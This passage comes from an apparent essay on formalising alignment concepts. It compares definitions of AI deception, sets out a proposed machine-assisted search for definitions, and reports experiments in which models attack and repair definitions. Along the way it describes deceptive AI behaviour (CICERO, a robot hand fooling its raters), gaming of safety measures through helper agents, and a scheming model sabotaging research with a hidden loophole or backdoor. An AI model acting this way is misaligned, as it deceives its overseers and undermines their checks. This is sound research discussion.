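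The method was also tested on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to them. The average error still shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The definition of an agent is strict enough to support this result because it requires success at many goals in the actual world. A robot that twitches at random maximises some utility function but fails this test. Richens and colleagues criticise the good regulator theorem of 1970 for lacking such strictness. Under that theorem, a fixed rule for choosing actions counts as a model even if it prescribes the same action in every state, so the theorem is weaker than its supporters' claim that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

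Richens and colleagues say they did not try to define goal-directed behaviour completely. They leave out environments that the agent can only partly observe, which include nearly all real ones. Their theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

For alignment, the largest omission is that an agent under this definition has no goal of its own and pursues whatever goal it is given, as a good assistant would. A robot that ignored every instruction and worked only to keep its camera covered would not count as an agent, because it would be bad at almost every goal except that one. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this robot, though people worried about hidden goals most want to detect systems of this kind.

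## Deception: one word, several definitions

A system with a hidden goal could pass its safety tests by misleading the people who run them. Researchers therefore want to show that a system doesn't deceive, but they disagree about what counts as deception. Many definitions require an intention to mislead, so applying them depends on when a system has a goal, which is also disputed.

Philosophers have argued for decades about how to define deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", is too broad because it includes honest mistakes and even a white object that looks red in a certain light. The traditional definition adds that the deceiver causes the false belief intentionally and knows or believes that it is false. This may be too narrow. If Michael convinces Gertrude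 that a dangerous bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is, the traditional definition doesn't count this as deception, because he doesn't believe the claim is false. Thomas Carson's definition does, because the deceiver only has to lack the belief that the claim is true.

None of these definitions requires a lie. Suppose Pavel is going to Pinsk and tells Trofim so, because he wants Trofim, who distrusts him, to conclude that he is going to Minsk. If Trofim does, Pavel has deceived him.

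### Belief and intention in a causal game

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni and colleagues used structural causal games to formalize a definition much like Carson's. These games are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The variables are chance events, agents' decisions and agents' utilities, and each agent chooses a policy for its own decisions.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definition with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

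An honest signaller retreats when it is weak, so the opponent attacks and the signaller gets 1 point. If it defends instead, the opponent holds back, because nine in ten defenders are strong, and the signaller gets 2. Always defending earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points on average, while honesty earns 2.8. A weak signaller that defends deceives its opponent if three conditions hold:

1. The signaller intentionally causes the opponent's decision.
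2. The opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong.
3. The signaller does not believe that it is strong.

In this framework, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true and would act differently if it had observed the proposition to be false. The opponent holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would attack if it had seen that the signaller was weak, so it believes that the signaller is strong.

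An agent intends an outcome if some other policy would be at least as good for the agent once the outcome was guaranteed. If the opponent were certain to hold back, the signaller would earn 3 points by being honest, more than the 2.9 it would earn by always defending. By this definition, the signaller intends its bluff to prevent the attack.

The signaller defends whatever its strength, so it doesn't count as believing either that it is strong or that it is weak. The definition still counts the bluff as deception because it uses Carson's weaker condition, which requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true. The traditional condition, that the deceiver believe the claim is false, would have excluded it.

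A small change of wording can determine whether a bluff counts as deception. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) adapt the definition to algorithms and require that the algorithm's behaviour would differ if the false claim were true. A weak signaller that defends behaves exactly as a strong one would, so the adapted definition excludes the bluff. A program could catch this error by checking the condition against the game, once somebody had decided that a bluff should count.

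Starace and colleagues also summarise what the 2023 paper proves. No agent can believe both a statement and its negation, because it would have to act in two incompatible ways. No agent can intentionally cause an outcome that it can't influence, because an outcome that is the same under every policy can't be the reason for choosing one policy over another. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its action really was a cause of that outcome. These theorems are evidence that the formal versions of belief and intention behave as people expect.

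The definition is also exact enough to use in training. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks each better-scoring policy for deception and adopts it only if it finds none. In the war game, the program found the honest policy, as did a simpler method that ignores the signaller's influence on the opponent during training. In a second game, the agent could earn points only by influencing another player's decision, and could sometimes earn more by misleading that player. The simpler method learned nothing there because it ignored this influence, while the program found the best honest policy. Both games are tiny, and the program has to check every possible situation.

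### Disputed and mistaken verdicts

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops the account of intention further. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway. He would still start it if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

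They also gave a counterexample to an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. In it, a recommendation algorithm earns reward when a user keeps watching. The best outcome for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but the algorithm cannot influence whether this happens. The earlier definition gets intention backwards by implying that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, because that outcome is best.

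Ward and colleagues test whether a real system intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and seeing whether the system changes its behaviour. GPT-4, told to make a user say "banana", hinted at a yellow fruit and stopped once the user had said the word. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

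One explanation is that GPT-4 didn't recognise what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Another is that it recognised their purpose from the start, and the new wording only changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. If so, the first translation may have been intentional. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Ward and colleagues proved that the test agrees with their definition of intention for agents that behave optimally under every change to their surroundings and never change course without a gain. It is unclear how closely language models meet these conditions.

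The three conditions for deception also have a gap, because they require the deceiver to cause the target's decision but not the target's false belief. Suppose a shopkeeper who hasn't seen the weather forecast halves the price of umbrellas, and a customer who wrongly expects rain buys one. She wouldn't have paid full price, and she wouldn't have bought one at all if she had known the day would be dry. The shopkeeper didn't deceive her, but all three conditions hold, because the shopkeeper intentionally caused the purchase and the customer has a false belief that the shopkeeper doesn't share.

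Also requiring that the shopkeeper caused the belief, which is the obvious repair, doesn't work with the behavioural definition of belief. At full price, the customer would have refused the umbrella whatever the weather, so her behaviour would not have shown any belief about rain. By this definition, she acquires the belief when the shopkeeper lowers the price, so the shopkeeper causes it and the added requirement is met.

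### Definitions without intention

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) avoids these difficulties by leaving intention out. It defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, so a system can deceive without literally having beliefs or goals. The paper argues that what matters for reducing risk is whether a system shows patterns of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human.

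Some of their examples would count under almost any definition. CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England protection. Other examples involve no apparent plan. OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using people's approval as the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it seemed to be holding the ball. This behavior resembles the cleaning robot's trick with the cloth, and it arose even though the system was unaware of the person judging it.

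*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) supports a similar approach to manipulation. Definitions based on an intention to trick people exclude manipulation that emerges unintentionally from a system's automated behaviour. This unintended manipulation may be a greater threat than people who use AI to manipulate others.

It is hard to tell what Park's definition covers. Park and colleagues exclude confabulation, in which a chatbot makes something up. They include the repetition of common misconceptions, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because the model is imitating text instead of seeking the truth. But a model that invents a citation may also be imitating text. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says it follows Park's definition, but it drops the phrase about pursuing another outcome and classifies hallucination as "behavioral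 deception".

*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) borrows its definition from the study of signals between animals. A signaller sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits or could benefit the signaller, the action is a reasonable response to the belief, and the belief differs from the signaller's own. The definition doesn't require intention, but it does require that the system have a belief and that some outcomes be good for the system, so much of the difficulty about goals remains.

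Their definition also doesn't require the receiver's belief to be false. Suppose a sales chatbot internally represents a sound car as faulty but persuades a buyer that the car is sound. The buyer's belief is true, but the signal still counts as deceptive under this definition. On the traditional view, the chatbot tried to deceive the buyer and failed. Elsewhere in the survey, Chen and colleagues themselves describe deception as causing false beliefs.

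To separate deception from errors that happen to benefit the sender, they add three signs of strategy. The misleading signal becomes more likely when it benefits the sender more, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments show that it changes what the receiver believes and does.

### Explaining why a model misled someone

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, September 2026) begins with a program that tosses two coins. One coin determines whether the program announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other determines whether it announces that it will tell the user. A quarter of the time, the program announces that it will trade and conceal the trade. This looks deceptive, but nothing in the program selects concealment because of its effect on the user.

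Shkolnikov accepts that a definition like Park's can help classify risks but calls it "too coarse for mechanistic attribution" (explaining why a model acted). He defines deceit as an output that misrepresents information the system has, where the system intends both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective, which can come from the system or from someone else. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) similarly requires that a deceiver privately keep an accurate representation of the facts while misleading someone else.

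Shkolnikov used two open language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to study four mistakes that researchers can make when they infer a deceptive mechanism from behaviour:

- **Assuming an earlier choice.** The models received an instruction to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later, they gave answers spread across all ten. Every run had the same text up to that point, so there was no hidden choice to lie about. When the prompt itself named the secret option, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability.
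- **Mistaking chance for preference.** A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a sampling rule then picks one. When the rule left a false answer available, it picked that answer about one time in five, although the models preferred the true answer in most of the cases tested.
- **Ignoring what the falsehood achieves.** In a story about insider trading, the preference for concealing the source of a tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma, and 13 for Qwen, when the manager didn't already know it. This suggests that the chance to mislead someone affected the answer. But the differences were only 8 points and 1 point when the question was negatively worded.
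- **Assuming the model invented the strategy.** Giving the models a strategy of concealment raised their preference for it by 48 and 24 points compared with giving them only an objective and a motive to conceal. Any strategy that the prompt doesn't supply may still come from the training text.

Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows that a model has a deceptive objective of its own. He also criticises *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. To find out what a model believed when it gave a wrong answer, the researchers later asked it an easier question. But the later answer shows what the model favours after reading the easier question, which may differ from what it believed earlier.

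### Four cases

The definitions are easier to compare on particular cases.

- **Hallucination:** a model invents a scientific reference. It has no information that the reference is false and gains nothing from the user's belief.
- **Flattery:** a user hopes that a supplement treats anxiety, and the model says that there is strong evidence for it. Raters in training approved of answers that agreed with them.
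- **Misleading truth:** a customer asks a sales assistant whether a heater is reliable. To win the sale, the assistant answers that nobody has ever returned one, but leaves out that the heater went on sale yesterday.
- **Game:** a user asks to play *Werewolf*, in which hidden werewolves pose as villagers. The model is a werewolf, says that it is a villager, and the user believes it.

The table assumes that each behaviour is part of a regular pattern, since several of the definitions require this.

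| Definition | Hallucination | Flattery | Misleading truth | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal game (2023) | No | Only if the model doesn't believe the claim and guaranteed approval would change its answer | Yes | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | No, unless the model repeats the error because it pays | Yes, if the model itself believes otherwise | Yes | Yes |
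| Shkolnikov | No | Only if the model prefers the answer because it misleads | Yes | Yes, with an objective supplied by the user |

The definitions differ most in the flattery case. Shi and colleagues, who give the supplement example, point out that the same sentence could have three causes. The model may lack accurate information, it may have learned to agree with users despite contrary evidence, or it may be trying to keep the user engaged. Park's definition doesn't require finding out which cause applies to a sycophantic model. The causal-game definition and Shkolnikov's do, and the cause can differ between models.

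All five definitions count true but misleading statements as deception, but researchers rarely test for them. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all 50 test for false statements, nine test for omissions, and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading.

The definitions also agree that the model deceives the user in the game, although many people would say that it did nothing wrong. Carson argues that when two hardened negotiators each expect the other to misstate their limits, their false statements are not lies, because neither vouches for the truth of what they say. But his argument is about lying, and a user who believes the model when it plays the werewolf still has a false belief that the model intended. A company that wants its assistant never to deceive users would need an exception for deception that the user agreed to, and would then have to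 define agreement.

### One missing definition or several purposes

Counterexamples refute some of these definitions. The white object refutes the dictionary definition as an account of what deceivers do, and the sleeping viewer refutes Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending an outcome. The coin-tossing program refutes any definition of intentional deceit based only on a single output. The umbrella refutes the three causal-game conditions as worded, and the bluff refutes the version adapted to algorithms. If deception requires a false belief, the sound car refutes Chen's conditions.

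Other definitions are only contested. The Stanford entry calls the bridge case not necessarily compelling, so anyone who thinks Michael was merely reckless can keep the traditional definition. Park's definition groups together behaviours with different causes, but it was meant to. Shkolnikov's definition excludes some habits that he readily calls harmful.

One could conclude that the right definition is still missing. Several of the failures support this, because the definitions' own supporters would want to fix them. Carson's definition improved on the traditional one for cases like the bluff, and someone may still find a version of the causal-game conditions that handles the umbrella case.

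The dispute about flattery is different because neither side is making a mistake that a counterexample could expose. A regulator who wants to protect patients from false medical claims has good reason to count the answer about the supplement as deception, whatever caused it. An engineer who has to fix the model needs to know the cause, since better training signals may cure a habit of agreeing but not a strategy for keeping users engaged. Similarly, in Carnap's example, zoologists gain by excluding whales from the definition of fish, but an official who inspects everything that boats bring ashore may not.

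Other authors also fit their definitions to a purpose. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes a legal definition that requires both intention and likely significant harm. That definition suits a law that restricts harmful practices, but it would exclude harmless lies that a psychologist might want to study. Starace and colleagues, who want to classify research projects by risk, look for intention in an algorithm's design.

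If the best definition of deception depends on its purpose, even a very good searcher will not find a single best one. Once people choose a purpose, the search could succeed, and machines might do much of it, since language models have some skill at analysing everyday concepts. Choosing the purpose might take people much less time than years of conceptual research. This possibility weakens the strong version of the bottleneck claim.

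Alignment theorists have a fairly clear purpose, which is to guarantee that a capable system will not deceive its operators, even if it looks for loopholes. A definition that requires intention would not cover a system that misleads its operators out of habit. A definition that counts every false belief is too strict, because some reader will misunderstand even an honest and careful report, and saying nothing can mislead people too. Park's definition avoids this problem by counting only systematic effects, but nobody has yet said exactly how regular a pattern of false beliefs must be to count.

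## How a machine search for definitions would work

The strong version of the bottleneck claim assumes that people will have to find the definitions. One objection is that machines able to prove theorems could also propose definitions, test them and discard most of them. Researchers have described parts of such a search, and the parts fit together into one procedure.

1. People write down desiderata, formally where they can, together with test cases. A test case is a small situation with a verdict, for example that an agent that builds an arm to press its own shutdown button is not corrigible. They set some of the desiderata and test cases aside for later.
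2. AI models propose thousands of candidate definitions in a formal language.
3. Provers try to show that a candidate is trivial because everything in its domain satisfies it, or nothing does. They also check the candidates against the desiderata and derive further consequences.
4. Optimisers look for the agent that scores highest under each remaining candidate, and for situations that two candidates classify differently.
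5. People read these results and give verdicts, which become new test cases. Steps 2 to 4 then start again.
6. When new verdicts no longer eliminate candidates, people try the survivors on the material they set aside and decide whether to accept one.

### How many verdicts people would have to give

Suppose a cleaning robot's world varies only in whether the floor is clean and whether a cloth covers the camera. There are four possible situations, and any set of them could be the definition of success, so there are 2⁴ = 16 definitions. A prover rejects two of these because one counts every situation as a success and the other counts none. A person then says that a clean floor with an uncovered camera is a success and that a dirty floor with an uncovered camera isn't. Four definitions fit both verdicts.

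| Definition of success | Clean floor, covered camera | Dirty floor, covered camera |
|---|---|---|
| The picture shows no dirt | Success | Success |
| The floor is clean | Success | Failure |
| The floor is clean and the camera is uncovered | Failure | Failure |
| The floor is clean exactly when the camera is uncovered | Failure | Success |

The optimiser selects the case where the floor is dirty and the camera is covered, because the four definitions don't all classify it the same way. The person calls it a failure, which eliminates the first and last definitions. One more verdict is enough to choose between the other two.

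This search saved no work, since the person had to judge all four situations. It would save work if there were far fewer candidate definitions than possible ways to classify the situations. A world with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million situations, too many for anyone to judge one by one. But fewer than 2¹⁰¹ definitions can be written in at most 100 bits, so if each verdict eliminates half of those that remain, about 100 verdicts are enough.

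That estimate assumes that the optimiser can always find a case that splits the candidates evenly and that people know the right verdict on it. It also assumes that the intended concept has a short definition. If it doesn't, the verdicts will either eliminate every candidate or leave one that is right only in the cases people judged.

### Hobson's brute-force search

Short definitions are also central to an earlier thought experiment by Donald Hobson, *Brute force searching for alignment*. Hobson assumes people have an AI that can safely maximise any score a program can calculate. They choose a property they don't understand, such as corrigibility or pursuing a goal the agent can't observe directly, and build many gridworlds in which they can calculate the right score. In one gridworld, the agent should maximise the number of blue blocks, but it sees only its immediate surroundings, and mirrors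 make one block look like several.

The AI then searches for a short program, at most a few pages long, that does well in all the gridworlds. Such a program is too short to store the facts about every world, so it has to learn about each one, and it may contain the general principle that people were missing. Hobson thinks such a search on 100 different two-player games should rediscover minimax, the method of choosing the move whose worst possible outcome is best. People treat the program the AI finds for the gridworlds as an untrusted suggestion. They read it, test it on toy problems and try to understand why it works.

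Hobson gives five conditions for success:

- The problem has a mathematically simple core.
- People recognise the core when they see it.
- The core also works outside toy problems.
- Few simple tricks work only on toy problems.
- People can easily devise enough gridworlds.

One commenter doubted that corrigibility and non-deceptiveness have simple cores. Someone replied that it might be enough to formalise a part of the concept with a simple core. Another commenter described the proposal as a way to get from a list of examples to a program with the desired property, but worried that the search might need a very powerful AI. In that case, people might have to understand the property before they could safely search for it.

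The condition about tricks is also hard to meet. Attainable utility preservation got the best possible result in all five of its gridworlds, but an agent with spare parts could still get around it by building a helper.

### Whether judging is easier than generating

The procedure saves effort only if people can judge a definition more easily than they could have thought of it. Jan Leike, a leading advocate of automating alignment research, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, and probably in alignment research too.

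Some of his evidence comes from computer science, where most researchers believe that P is not equal to NP. This implies that for some problems, finding a solution is much harder than checking one. Sport is another example, since spectators can tell who is winning a match they lack the skill to play in.

Leike also cites the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Writing a paper for it typically takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

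The principle has exceptions. Without laboratory equipment, buyers can't tell whether a food supplement works, and signing your name is easier than checking whether a signature is genuine. Leike granted that his examples do not prove the principle for alignment research, and that researchers largely disagree about which conceptual work counts as progress. But he pointed out that if the principle were false, people would have the same problem without AI, because a researcher who solved alignment could not convince anyone else.

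Although definitions are quick to read, people have often taken a long time to judge them. A published proof that Pareto optimality is trivial for AIXI took thirteen years to appear, and Harms took seventeen months to find the flaw in his formula for power. Both arguments were short once somebody looked for them. With provers and optimisers, researchers could have searched for them on the first day, so these tools make definitions easier to judge.

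Leike's own plan for formal work starts at a later point. *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022) describes a complete solution with four parts:

- a formal theory of what it means for a system to be aligned with a person
- a fair process for finding out what people value
- methods for training aligned systems
- proofs that particular systems are aligned

A theorem prover could check statements in this theory. The theory would have to deal with inconsistent human preferences and tasks the person can't understand. It would also have to identify which parts of a complex system make up an agent, or avoid the question. Once the theory existed, machines could in principle search for training algorithms that satisfy it.

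That search begins only after someone has found the definition. Leike wrote that he was not sure how to approach the theory, and his estimates of its difficulty spanned many more orders of magnitude than his estimates for the proofs. He expected every part to need a lot of automation.

### Which step could have caught each failure

The table sorts earlier failures by the step of the procedure that could have exposed them.

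| Kind of failure | Case | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty definition | Pareto optimality for AIXI | A prover: every policy satisfies it |
| Empty definition | Having a goal, defined as maximising some utility function | A prover: every system satisfies it |
| Unacceptable consequence | Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence | A prover: "do nothing" can score close to the maximum |
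| Unacceptable consequence | Utility indifference | An optimiser: the agent arranges its own shutdown after bad luck |
| Unacceptable consequence | Harms's formula for power | An optimiser: an AI that ruins the world scores highest |
| Unacceptable consequence | The causal-game conditions for deception | A test case: the umbrella seller counts as a deceiver |
| Omission from the world model | Attainable utility preservation | A larger gridworld with parts for building a helper |
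| Omission from the world model | Nayebi's one-round game | A larger game in which the agent can rewire itself |
| True theorem about the wrong thing | Turner's theorems about POWER | Human judgement, helped by studies of how training works |
| True theorem about the wrong thing | Safe interruptibility, if taken as a definition of corrigibility | Human judgement of a robot that dismantles its off switch |
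| No single target | Deception | Nothing, until people choose a purpose |
| No single target | Goal-directedness | Nothing, until people decide whether a thermostat has a goal |

The procedure works best at finding definitions that are empty, meaning that everything satisfies them, and definitions that have unacceptable consequences. The researcher doesn't need to suspect a particular flaw, because the machines can check whether anything fails to satisfy each definition and what scores highest under it. A person still has to recognise that a result is unacceptable, which is easy if the result is an AI that ruins the world but harder if it involves an ordinary act, such as a shopkeeper selling an umbrella.

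The table relies on hindsight. An optimiser would have found nothing wrong with Harms's formula in his dinner example, because the example included no poison. If the cleaning robot's world had no cloth, "the floor is clean" and "the picture shows no dirt" would agree in every situation, so no verdict could distinguish them. Models could propose additions to a world, such as a cloth, a poisoned dish or a box of spare parts, but nobody could be sure that the list was complete.

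When there is no single target, machines can't settle which definition to use, but they can help people see what they are choosing between. A prover can show that desiderata conflict, as computability, coherence and Gaifman inductivity do for logical uncertainty. An optimiser can find the simplest case that counts as deception under one definition but not another.

### Carlsmith on conceptual research

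The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work by whether a number goes up, such as a model's accuracy in predicting text, ordinary science by experiments, and mathematics by proofs. In what he calls conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs help much, so people can only evaluate the work by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, but he also includes attempts to formalise the concepts used in alignment.

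Carlsmith thinks conceptual work is harder to evaluate than empirical work because people have a weak record of agreeing about it. This matters for automation because developers can train a model on any reliable measure of success. Without one, the model may learn to flatter its evaluators or to cheat, or it may produce work that nobody knows how to judge. Africa called formalisation the main bottleneck for a similar reason.

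Whether research counts as conceptual in this sense depends on the checks available, not on the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because people could test it with mathematics and experiments. Logical induction is a borderline case. Carlsmith lists it as conceptual, but Garrabrant and colleagues could support their criterion with theorems as well as arguments. The search procedure is meant to provide similar support for other definitions by turning as much of the judgement as possible into proofs and counterexamples. People would still have to argue about whether a definition's consequences are acceptable, but they would have specific cases to discuss.

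Carlsmith also gives reasons for hope. Analytic philosophers often agree about which arguments are good even when they disagree about the big questions, and he already considered leading AI models better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates. He expects automated experiments to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether an AI assistant helps people notice mistakes they had overlooked. They could also keep recent results in a specialised field out of a model's training data, then test whether non-specialists can reach those results with the model's help.

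He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts without first making major conceptual advances. That AI could then do much of the conceptual work.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reported that his team had worked for much of 2025 on difficult tasks that lacked clear standards of success, but had made little progress. The team's best guess was that the tasks for which it had reliable labels didn't benefit from reasoning. He still thought that for some research problems people could write a scoring guide, let models optimise their work against it, and revise it until it was hard to cheat. Chen, Wen and Kirchner divide the work similarly in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, with people choosing the benchmarks and AI agents searching for training methods.

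All of this assumes that the models are trying to help. Carlsmith warns that a model with aims of its own might sabotage research or hold back its best work. Such a model could propose a definition with a loophole without disclosing it. A proof checker wouldn't catch this, because every theorem about the definition could be correct. In a comparable example from Leike, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this will approve the training code.

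### Checking that nothing is missing

A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that researchers can usually check a model's answer when it names an important idea that a theory lacks, but have no way to check an answer that nothing is missing. The reader had already seen models approve of a theory without mentioning that it rested on a confusion.

Engineers face this problem too, because an engineer who asks an AI for a faster design can't verify that the AI hasn't overlooked a better one. But the engineer only loses some speed, whereas researchers who miss a loophole in a definition of corrigibility may trust a system that resists correction.

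In a small formal world, machines can fully answer a precise question about what is missing. In the garden and library example, a program can score every possible AI. The objection applies to everything the formal world leaves out.

Researchers could estimate how many flaws in a definition they have missed with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws and another, working independently, finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first reviewer's list. The second reviewer found half of the flaws on that list and so probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the two found 25, so about 5 are still undiscovered.

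The estimate will be too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. If both are versions of one AI model, 14 of the second reviewer's 15 flaws might be on the first one's list. The same calculation then gives a total of about 21, the number they found together, so the definition seems to have almost no undiscovered flaws even if both reviewers have missed another dozen. A comment under *Alignment is not solved* describes this as a general danger of automated research. Human scientists make different mistakes and correct each other, while closely related models may share errors of judgement. The reviewers in a search for definitions should therefore include people and models with different training.

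### Satisfying the desiderata without capturing the concept

A definition can satisfy every desideratum on a list and still not fit the intended concept, and a large search makes this more likely. Suppose one candidate in a million fits the concept, and one in a thousand of the others satisfies the whole list by accident. A search through a million candidates will then produce about 1,000 wrong definitions for each right one. Searching more candidates doesn't improve this ratio, and training models to satisfy the list could worsen it, because they would learn to exploit gaps like the one that rewards silence under Nayebi's scheme.

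People should keep some desiderata out of the search and use them to test the definitions it finds. If a wrong definition has an independent, even chance of satisfying each of ten such desiderata, only about one in 1,000 wrong definitions will satisfy them all. In practice desiderata overlap, so they would eliminate fewer. They also lose their value as a test once researchers have repeatedly used them to choose between candidates.

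Logical induction shows how convincing such a test can be, since most of the desiderata it satisfies followed from the criterion as theorems. If a machine had searched for a definition that met all of them, meeting them would have been much weaker evidence that the definition fit. The test was not fully independent, since the designers knew the whole list when they chose their criterion.

### Definitions that come from problems

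Peter Scholze found the definition of diamonds harder than the proofs about them. In a passage that Bessis quotes, he writes that it is impossible to find the right definitions "by pure thought", and that mathematicians first have to find problems that they can't solve without a new concept. He also told Plus Magazine that he often begins with only a vague vision and looks for the notions that capture the essence of a phenomenon.

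Quanta Magazine's *Two Researchers Are Rebuilding Mathematics From the Ground Up* (2026) gives an example from Scholze's own work. In 2013 he and Bhargav Bhatt defined a kind of set, without naming it, in a paper about something else. Scholze didn't think much of it. Dustin Clausen arrived at the same definition independently and, after moving to Bonn in 2018, persuaded Scholze that it deserved closer study. Clausen and Scholze called the objects condensed sets and proposed them as a replacement for topological spaces, which mathematicians have used since 1914 to study shapes without measuring distances.

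In 2019 Scholze published lecture notes that used condensed sets to give a clean proof of coherent duality, an important theorem whose earlier proof was roundabout and technical. According to Johan Commelin, who later worked with Scholze, this proof motivated mathematicians around the world to form groups to study the notes. The definition of condensed sets had been in print for about six years by then. A machine search in 2013 could have listed it among thousands of candidates, and people might well have ignored it.

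Scholze wants definitions that make interesting theorems easy to state and prove. Provers could test part of this automatically by re-proving a library of known theorems with a candidate definition and measuring how much shorter the proofs become. If problems reveal good definitions, as Scholze thinks, then machines that solve problems quickly should also speed up the search for definitions. Alignment researchers could try a candidate on hundreds of toy problems in a day, whereas Harms found the flaw in his formula only when a reader asked him to work through one.

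One reason for doubt, according to Bessis, is that a machine may be able to solve a hard problem without any new concepts. Mathematicians used to need new concepts to solve such problems, so a solution was good evidence that someone had found one. Bessis quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt on how AI models did on ten research questions in February 2026. People often introduced useful new objects and terms in their solutions, while the models usually "just plow ahead". Bessis thinks AI may surpass people at solving problems long before it becomes good at building concepts.

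Even clumsy machine proofs can show where a concept is missing. If the same long argument appears in fifty proofs, people or models can look for a definition that would let them make the argument once. Models could do this without starting from a vague idea of the concept, as long as their objective favored shorter proofs.

Shorter proofs are better evidence for a definition in mathematics than in alignment, because they show that the definition is fruitful but not that it fits something outside mathematics. A definition of deception could make dozens of theorems easy to prove and still exclude the misleading answers that real models give. Alignment researchers would therefore need to test definitions on problems taken from real systems as well as from toy worlds.

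The history of topological spaces also suggests that people would have to keep revising their requirements for a definition. One of the main complaints about these spaces is that they combine badly with algebra. Mathematicians explain this fault in the language of category theory, which dates from 1945, so nobody could have listed that requirement in 1914. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, told Quanta Magazine that Scholze and Clausen were solving "a problem we didn't know we had".

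## What experiments show about machines making and judging definitions

Researchers have tested parts of such a search, mostly on everyday concepts and elementary mathematics. Some experiments had machines propose or repair definitions, and others measured how well models judge concepts, arguments and research ideas.

### Attacking and repairing definitions

Philosophers often analyse a concept by proposing a definition, looking for a counterexample and repairing the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models do the same for 20 everyday concepts, including friend, game, expert and lying. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition of each. A friend, for example, was a person you like who also likes you. One copy of a model described a case that the definition got wrong, another copy or a different model revised the definition,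 and the cycle repeated. The instructions ruled out switching to a different concept, making the definition trivial or merely listing exceptions.

In the longest chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and many of the later ones read like lists of special cases. By Claude Opus 4.5's ratings, accuracy rose modestly in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% at the start to 9% at the end.

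Valid counterexamples probably became rarer because the models ran out of good objections while the definitions still had faults. Better definitions could also explain the fall, but then their accuracy ratings should have kept rising. Opus accepted only 21% of the counterexamples in these chains, so about four in five repairs responded to an objection that wasn't valid.

Drucker and Mahowald also ran ten-round chains in which Opus 4.5, a stronger model, took both roles. It accepted 69% of its own first counterexamples, but only 17% to 30% of those in the second half of the chain. Showing the model all the earlier counterexamples and repairs made no difference. Some chains also repeated earlier changes. The model added and removed the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just know facts, about four times per chain.

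To check Opus's grading, the two authors and three graduate students in philosophy judged 60 counterexamples from the Opus chains. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60% of the same items. Of the 300 human verdicts, 108 differed from Opus's, and in 96 of those the person rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted. The rates of valid counterexamples based on Opus's grading are therefore probably too high.

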